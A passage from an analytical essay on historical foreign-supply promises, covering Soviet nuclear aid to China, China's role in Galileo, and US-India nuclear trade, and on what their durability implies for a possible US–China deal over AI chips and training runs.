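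Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb by 1964 without the earlier Soviet help. China kept the reactor, the trained engineers and the partly built factories. Although Moscow broke its promise, China was better off than if it had never accepted the help. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the bomb and deprived Moscow of its leverage.

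Khrushchev made another offer on 29 November 1963. He proposed more trade, help with the oil and mining industries, and the return of Soviet specialists, but did not offer nuclear help. He also asked Beijing to stop its public attacks on the Soviet party. The Communist Party of China (1964) replied the following February that "the Chinese people cannot trust you". It said that Moscow had withdrawn 1,390 experts within a month in 1960 and scrapped 257 joint projects. It argued that a country that broke such contracts should pay compensation, and offered to send Chinese experts to the Soviet Union if it needed them.

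Distrust and the two parties' quarrel over communist doctrine are better explanations for this refusal. China's progress on the bomb does not explain it, because the offer concerned other industries. China later published the letters to win over other communist parties, so the letters may exaggerate how firmly it had ruled out Soviet help.

Chinese leaders have since treated the bomb as proof that self-reliance works. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without its nuclear weapons and satellites China would not count as an influential power. In 1999 Jiang Zemin gave medals to 23 scientists who had worked on them. Xi Jinping continues this tradition when he warns that China cannot buy core technology. Shen and Xia note that Chinese histories concentrate on what the country did alone after 1959. Official accounts therefore give more weight to the broken promise than to the benefits of the earlier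 help. This probably lowers q, the probability Beijing assigns to any foreign promise lasting.

### China's share in Galileo

The American military runs GPS and could deny other countries its signals in a war. The European Union planned its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, and in 2003 agreed to let China take part. China already had a simple regional system called BeiDou. In the agreement, published by the Council of the EU, the two sides acknowledged the "advanced state" of China's work on satellite navigation. China pledged 200 million euros, 70 million of it for the development phase, and in October 2004 its representative joined the body managing that phase, according to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe*.

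China never got the influence over Galileo that it expected. A new EU agency took over the programme at the beginning of 2007, and China had no seat on it. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* suggests that Chinese officials could reasonably have felt humiliated after paying to join and then being shut out of the governing bodies. In *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, Dinerman thinks China wanted to launch Galileo satellites on its own rockets and learn how to build a modern system. If he is right, China may have got part of what it wanted.

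China began building BeiDou-2, a much improved system, before it knew how the partnership would turn out. The Chinese government dates the start to 2004, the year China joined Galileo's management body, so exclusion cannot explain the decision to build it, though it may have sped up the work. China also had ordinary commercial reasons for wanting a second system. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*, an article in the *Asia-Pacific Journal*, describes how disputes among the companies hired to build Galileo had put the project in crisis. BeiDou began regional service in 2012 and global service in 2020.

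Anyone can use Galileo's open signal for free, though Europe did not offer China a new role in running the system. Many phones sold in China receive the signal alongside GPS and BeiDou. China has kept BeiDou despite having access to foreign signals, partly because its military needs a signal that no foreign government can turn off.

This case is a reason for caution about inferring from China's chip programme that Beijing expects permanent exclusion. Beijing paid for a share in a foreign system and began building a substitute at almost the same time, as a government would if it wanted access but doubted that it would last.

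### India and nuclear trade

India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter export rules. A 1978 American law barred exports of reactors and fuel to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to international inspectors, which India refused to do. The United States had promised in 1963 to fuel the Tarapur power station for 30 years, but stopped in the early 1980s, and France took over the supply. In 1992 the Suppliers Group made inspection of all sites a general condition of supply.

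India developed its own reactors from the Canadian design, learned to make the special materials they needed, and tested more nuclear weapons in 1998. But this independence limited how much electricity it could generate, because India mines little uranium. By 2008 its reactors were running at about half of their capacity for lack of fuel.

In 2005 President George W. Bush offered to restore civilian nuclear trade with India. In return, India would separate its civilian and military sites and open 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, to inspection. The other eight reactors and India's weapons would not be inspected. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver in September 2008. India accepted the deal, although left-wing parties that feared dependence on Washington withdrew their support for the government, which then had to win a confidence vote to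 survive.

American law would end the cooperation if India tested another weapon. India therefore secured American support for a reserve of foreign fuel large enough to guard against interruptions. In its agreement with the inspectors, India also reserved the right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped. These terms raised R, the value of the deal to India if other countries broke their promises, which made the deal easier to accept.

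India's home programme survived, and in 2021 the country connected a larger reactor of its own design to the grid. It now also imports uranium from several countries. The results for the United States were more mixed. American companies had hoped to sell reactors but built none in India in the 15 years after the waiver, partly because a 2010 Indian law made suppliers liable for accidents. Critics objected that imported uranium would let India keep more of its own for weapons. The United States also wanted India as a partner against a rising China, which gave it reasons to accept a deal that required so little of India.

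### How long the promises lasted

The four cases include eight promises of foreign supply that the recipient accepted.

| Promise | How long it held | What the recipient had afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US to Britain, 1943: joint work on the bomb | 3 years | Scientists' knowledge; its own bomb in 1952 |
| Soviet Union to China, 1957: bomb model and designs | 20 months | A partly built industry; its own bomb in 1964 |
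| US to Britain, 1958: warhead designs | 68 years so far, with less help from 1963 to 1971 | British-made warheads |
| US to Britain, 1961: share in Skybolt | About 1 year | No long-range missile under development, until the US offered Polaris |
| US to Britain, 1962: submarine missiles | 64 years so far | American missiles with British warheads |
| US to India, 1963: fuel for Tarapur | Under 20 years | Fuel from France |
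| Europe to China, 2003: share in Galileo | About 3 years | BeiDou |
| US and other suppliers to India, 2008: nuclear trade | 18 years so far | Its own weapons and reactors, and foreign uranium |

Four of the eight lasted ten years. If Beijing took that record as a guide and put q at 0.5, then on the earlier illustrative numbers it could accept an offer that let it keep its chip industry, which requires a q of 0.11, or a halt to its largest training runs, which requires 0.33. It would narrowly refuse to close a strong chip industry, which requires 0.56. But neither of the promises made to China lasted more than about three years, and Beijing would probably give those more weight.

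The cases also fit the acceptance condition. Britain and India accepted offers that let them keep their nuclear programmes once those programmes were working, and China kept BeiDou while it was in Galileo. The leader never asked any of the three countries to close its programme in return, so these cases do not show how a country with a strong home industry would respond to that demand.

Britain came closest to giving something up when it ended work on one of its missiles because it expected to receive Skybolt from the United States. The United States then cancelled Skybolt, which left Britain badly exposed. Kennedy offered Polaris within weeks, but only because he wanted to preserve the alliance. China could not count on similar treatment from Washington.

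### How far the cases apply to AI

These four cases are a small and selective sample. The three countries involved all built what others had denied them, which makes home programmes look more durable than they usually are. South Korea and Taiwan gave up work on nuclear weapons under American pressure. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its leader. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya had weaker programmes than Britain or India, so they had worse alternatives to a deal. Including them would support the condition, which implies that weak programmes are easier to bargain away, though Libya's experience would also give other governments a reason to refuse a similar offer.

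The comparison also mixes allies with rivals. The longest-lasting promises went to Britain, which shared an enemy with the United States. An alliance did not guarantee that a promise would be kept, since the Soviet Union and China were still allies when Moscow broke its promise to Beijing. None of the cases involves a leading country giving a current rival lasting access to its most important technology, as an American offer to share advanced AI with China would require.

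AI also changes much faster than the older technologies. A bomb design from the early 1950s was still enough to make China a nuclear power in 1964, and BeiDou was useful even though it reached global service decades after GPS. A Chinese accelerator released five years late would face a different market. A single transfer of chips or model weights would also become outdated much sooner than the Soviet training did, so China would depend more on whether the promise lasted.
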